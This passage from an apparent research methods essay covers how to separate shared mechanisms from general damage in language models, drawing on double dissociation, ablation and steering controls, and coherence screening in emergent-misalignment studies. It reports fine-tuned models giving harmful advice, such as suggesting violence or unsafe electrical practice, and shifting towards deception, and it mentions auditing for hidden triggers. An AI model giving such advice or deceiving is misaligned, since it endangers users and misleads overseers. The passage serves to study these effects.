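As with clustering, the investigator should therefore report the comparison with and without the breakdowns, and should also read the breakdowns. In the audit, the candidate and the degraded model tie in both analyses, at 54.6% and 38%. Nothing favours the candidate, then, unless the breakdowns contain something that can't be seen in the totals. This might be a trigger such as "teaspoon", or an odd phrase that both models repeat and no background model does. If all 280 outputs are empty, only the choice of questions could still be informative.

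### Double dissociation

None of these comparisons can establish a common mechanism. To establish one, researchers usually interfere with part of each model and see what stops working. But damage to one part of a complicated system may disturb all the rest, a problem neuropsychologists have argued about since the 1950s.

Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the argument to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. In 1955, Teuber suggested that a large enough brain injury might have two effects, a specific one that depends on its location and a general one that depends on its size. Injuries to the temporal lobes impair people's ability to tell visual patterns apart. If the same patients can still tell objects apart by touch, the temporal lobes could be specialised for vision, or visual discrimination could just be easier to disrupt.

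Teuber's solution was to look for a second patient, with an injury elsewhere, who had the opposite problem. If one patient can do only the first of two tasks and the other can do only the second, the pair form a double dissociation. The first task can't be both easier and harder to disrupt than the second.

In a famous pair of memory cases, one patient, HM, could repeat six digits after surgery on both temporal lobes but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. According to the leading theory of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so KF's condition should have been impossible. The two cases persuaded many researchers that there was another route into long-term memory.

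The fact that two abilities fail together is poor evidence that they depend on the same component. Davies explains that separate components may lie so close together in the brain that almost any injury to one also damages the other. If two behaviours disappear together when a researcher damages a language model, the result is equally ambiguous.

### The limits of double dissociation

Even two opposite patterns can come from a single damaged system. Tim Shallice, a British neuropsychologist, showed how this can happen if two tasks respond differently to the same damage. Suppose that task I survives mild damage but then collapses, while task II declines steadily. Two patients might have these scores (the numbers are invented):

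| Patient | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| A, mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| B, severe damage | 10% | 30% |

For a double dissociation, Shallice required the scores to cross over, so that patient A does better than patient B on one task and B does better than A on the other. Different amounts of damage to a single resource can't produce that pattern as long as damage never improves performance. If A does better than B on both tasks, B may just have more of the same damage, even if A does better on task I than on task II and B does better on task II than on task I.

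A crossover still doesn't prove that the tasks depend on separate systems. Shallice's own counterexample is two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each can see where the other can't, but nobody would conclude that the two areas have separate visual systems. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives the example of one person allergic to prawns and another allergic to peanuts. The same digestive system handles both foods, apart from small chemical differences.

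Chater also points out that a task may have a backup. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard with it. Someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. The two injuries produce a double dissociation even though both tasks normally use the legs and the right hand. A language model might have backups too, so a part it normally relies on can seem unimportant when a researcher removes it.

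*Systemic neuropsychology* makes a related criticism that applies more directly to neural networks, noting that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks with no clearly separable components. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, accepts that such artefacts are possible but argues that they are probably not critical, because studies of patients and of healthy people support similar theories. Davies holds that a double dissociation supports separate components when they are the best available explanation. That seems right for language models too, and it makes the conclusion depend on how many other explanations the researcher has tested.

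### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on a machine that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the processor from an early Atari games console, removed the 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied one at a time, and checked whether the console could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

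Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, but Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that there are Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors perform simple operations such as addition, so one that only Donkey Kong needs among these three games might well be necessary for a fourth.

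If Jonas and Kording had tested only Donkey Kong, at least 1,560 transistors that the processor needs for everything would have looked like parts of a Donkey Kong mechanism. Comparing the results with those from the other two games prevents that mistake, but it doesn't reveal what the remaining transistors do. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. For language models, this favours narrow tests, such as copying one name, over broad ones, such as writing an essay.

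### Removing or steering parts of a language model

Researchers mainly interfere with language models by removing a component, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero, or by steering the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its hidden representations. Suppose two models both stop copying names from the prompt after a few heads are removed from each. The heads might do the same job in both models, or the removal might have damaged both so badly that neither can do anything.

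The next table shows what a convincing result might look like in one of the models. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Heads removed | Names copied correctly | Sums solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| Suspected copying heads | 30% | 86% |
| The same number of random heads | 91% | 85% |
| Heads thought to matter for sums | 92% | 40% |

The random heads show that removing this many heads does little damage by itself. The score on sums, an unrelated task, fell only from 90% to 86%, which suggests that the model still works. The pattern reverses in the last row, so copying can't simply be the more fragile of the two abilities. If removing the suspected heads had reduced both scores to 30%, general damage would have explained the result equally well.

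Finding this pattern in a second model would be evidence that both models have heads specialised for copying. It wouldn't show that the heads work the same way, since Mahaut and Franzon found two heads that took part in loops with different beginnings even within one model.

Steering needs an additional control because it can damage a model's writing. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the average coherence score was 49.3 for steered models, compared with about 88 for models given written instructions instead. Relevance to the topic was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of instruction. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that strong steering can also produce repetitive text because it pushes a model's representations away from their normal values. Two strongly steered models may therefore both loop simply because the steering was too strong.

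A random vector of the same length as the one being tested is a useful control, but it may do too little damage. Models are much more sensitive to some directions than others, so two vectors of equal length can do very different amounts of damage. A stricter control lengthens the random vector until the text is as incoherent as it is under the tested vector. If the behaviour of interest appears in both cases, it probably comes from the damage.

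### How misalignment researchers screen out incoherent answers

Research on emergent misalignment has had to separate a shared mechanism from general damage. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Other researchers have produced the effect in many models, and some attribute it to a common mechanism, a "misaligned persona" that fine-tuning strengthens. But fine-tuning can also damage a model, and a damaged model may give bad advice without any change in its character.

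Betley's group handles this by having a language model judge each answer twice, once for alignment and once for coherence, on scales from 0 to 100. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a later paper that Betley co-wrote, gives the order of the steps. The researchers first exclude answers that merely repeat the training task, such as a block of code in reply to an ordinary question. They then drop every answer with a coherence score of 50 or less, and those without a numerical alignment score. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30:

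misalignment rate = (coherent answers with alignment below 30)/(all coherent answers)

The screen keeps gibberish from counting as misalignment, but it also makes the misalignment rate depend on how many answers pass. Suppose a steered model gives 1,000 answers, all coherent, and 100 are misaligned, for a rate of 10%. With stronger steering, only 250 of the 1,000 answers are coherent, but 100 of those are still misaligned, so the rate rises to 40%. Researchers should therefore also report misaligned answers as a share of all answers, along with the number excluded.

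*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) combined this screening with random interventions. Nadaf had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences between the model's hidden representations in the two cases gave a small set of directions, or subspace, associated with recklessness. When Nadaf removed this subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions changed nothing. Adding the reckless direction to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

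General damage is a poor explanation for the first result, because average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 when Nadaf removed the subspace. The comparison with the trained task is less reassuring, because the intervention also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it had been trained on. It may have blocked everything the model learned from that training, not just the spread to other subjects. The random control may also have been too weak. In a related measurement on the model's weights, Nadaf found that a measure of the model's behaviour curved about seven times as sharply along the reckless directions as along random ones, so the same amount of change might have a greater effect along the reckless directions, whatever they represent.

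### Is coherence screening enough?

Several studies have since found that the screen misses important kinds of damage and that its results depend on arbitrary choices. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored identical answers with different judges and slightly different rules for scores that fall exactly on a cutoff. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The cutoff rule can matter because judges give some scores more often than others. The judge in Nadaf's study, for example, gave only about ten different alignment scores.

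Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological text, 4.52% did. A rate of 5% after training on insecure code would therefore be weak evidence that the code's insecurity had any special effect. But these models may really have become misaligned, in which case the odd material is another cause of the effect and not a harmless control. The rates alone aren't enough to tell which description is correct.

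A fluent answer can also be wrong because the model has lost knowledge. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets and read the answers that the standard judge had marked as misaligned. In one answer, the model assured a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into a single hole of an electrical outlet. This answer is dangerous but easy to understand, so it passes a coherence screen. Hao and Andrews attribute it to ignorance about electrical outlets. Other answers imitated the fiction or database queries in the fine-tuning data. The measured misalignment rates fell when Hao and Andrews described this data to the judge and told it to ignore such imitation.

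Differences in the length of training examples can produce a misleading result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. After only 40 safe examples the model seemed to recover, and the second round of risky advice no longer made it misaligned. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. All their measurements used the usual cutoffs for alignment and coherence.

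Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to build the missing controls into one test. (The two papers share several authors, so this is a follow-up to Gupta and colleagues' criticisms more than an independent check of them.) They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets that can cause misalignment. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after training, and calculated the shift in each as:

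shift = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now always behaves badly. The controls had average shifts near 0, so fine-tuning on those prompts was not enough to cause the effect. This doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues' result, because their harmless data was much stranger than good answers to ordinary questions. A convincing control may need to be as unusual as the data suspected of causing the effect.

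The researchers also tested general ability and flagged any model that lost more than 5 percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Change in coherent answers | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 points | −5.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 points | +0.3 points |

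Damage can't explain the whole pattern, since Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence but had a much smaller shift than Ministral. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that some of Ministral's shift may still come from lost ability. They also warn that when many answers are incoherent, the coherent ones are a "possibly skewed subset".

Excluding incoherent answers can leave the misalignment rate very uncertain. Suppose that 230 of a model's 1,000 answers are incoherent, and that 77 of the other 770 are misaligned, a rate of 10%. If all 1,000 answers had been coherent, the overall rate could have been anywhere from 7.7%, with none of the 230 misaligned, to 30.7%, with all of them misaligned. With only 9 incoherent answers and a 10% rate among the rest, the range would be about 9.9% to 10.8%. The screen therefore works best when few answers are incoherent, which is also when it is least needed.

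Equal misalignment rates are also weak evidence of a common mechanism. Domingues and colleagues scored all 104 fine-tuned models on eight questions from Betley's group and found 1,317 pairs of models with identical misalignment rates. In 68% of these pairs, the models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception.
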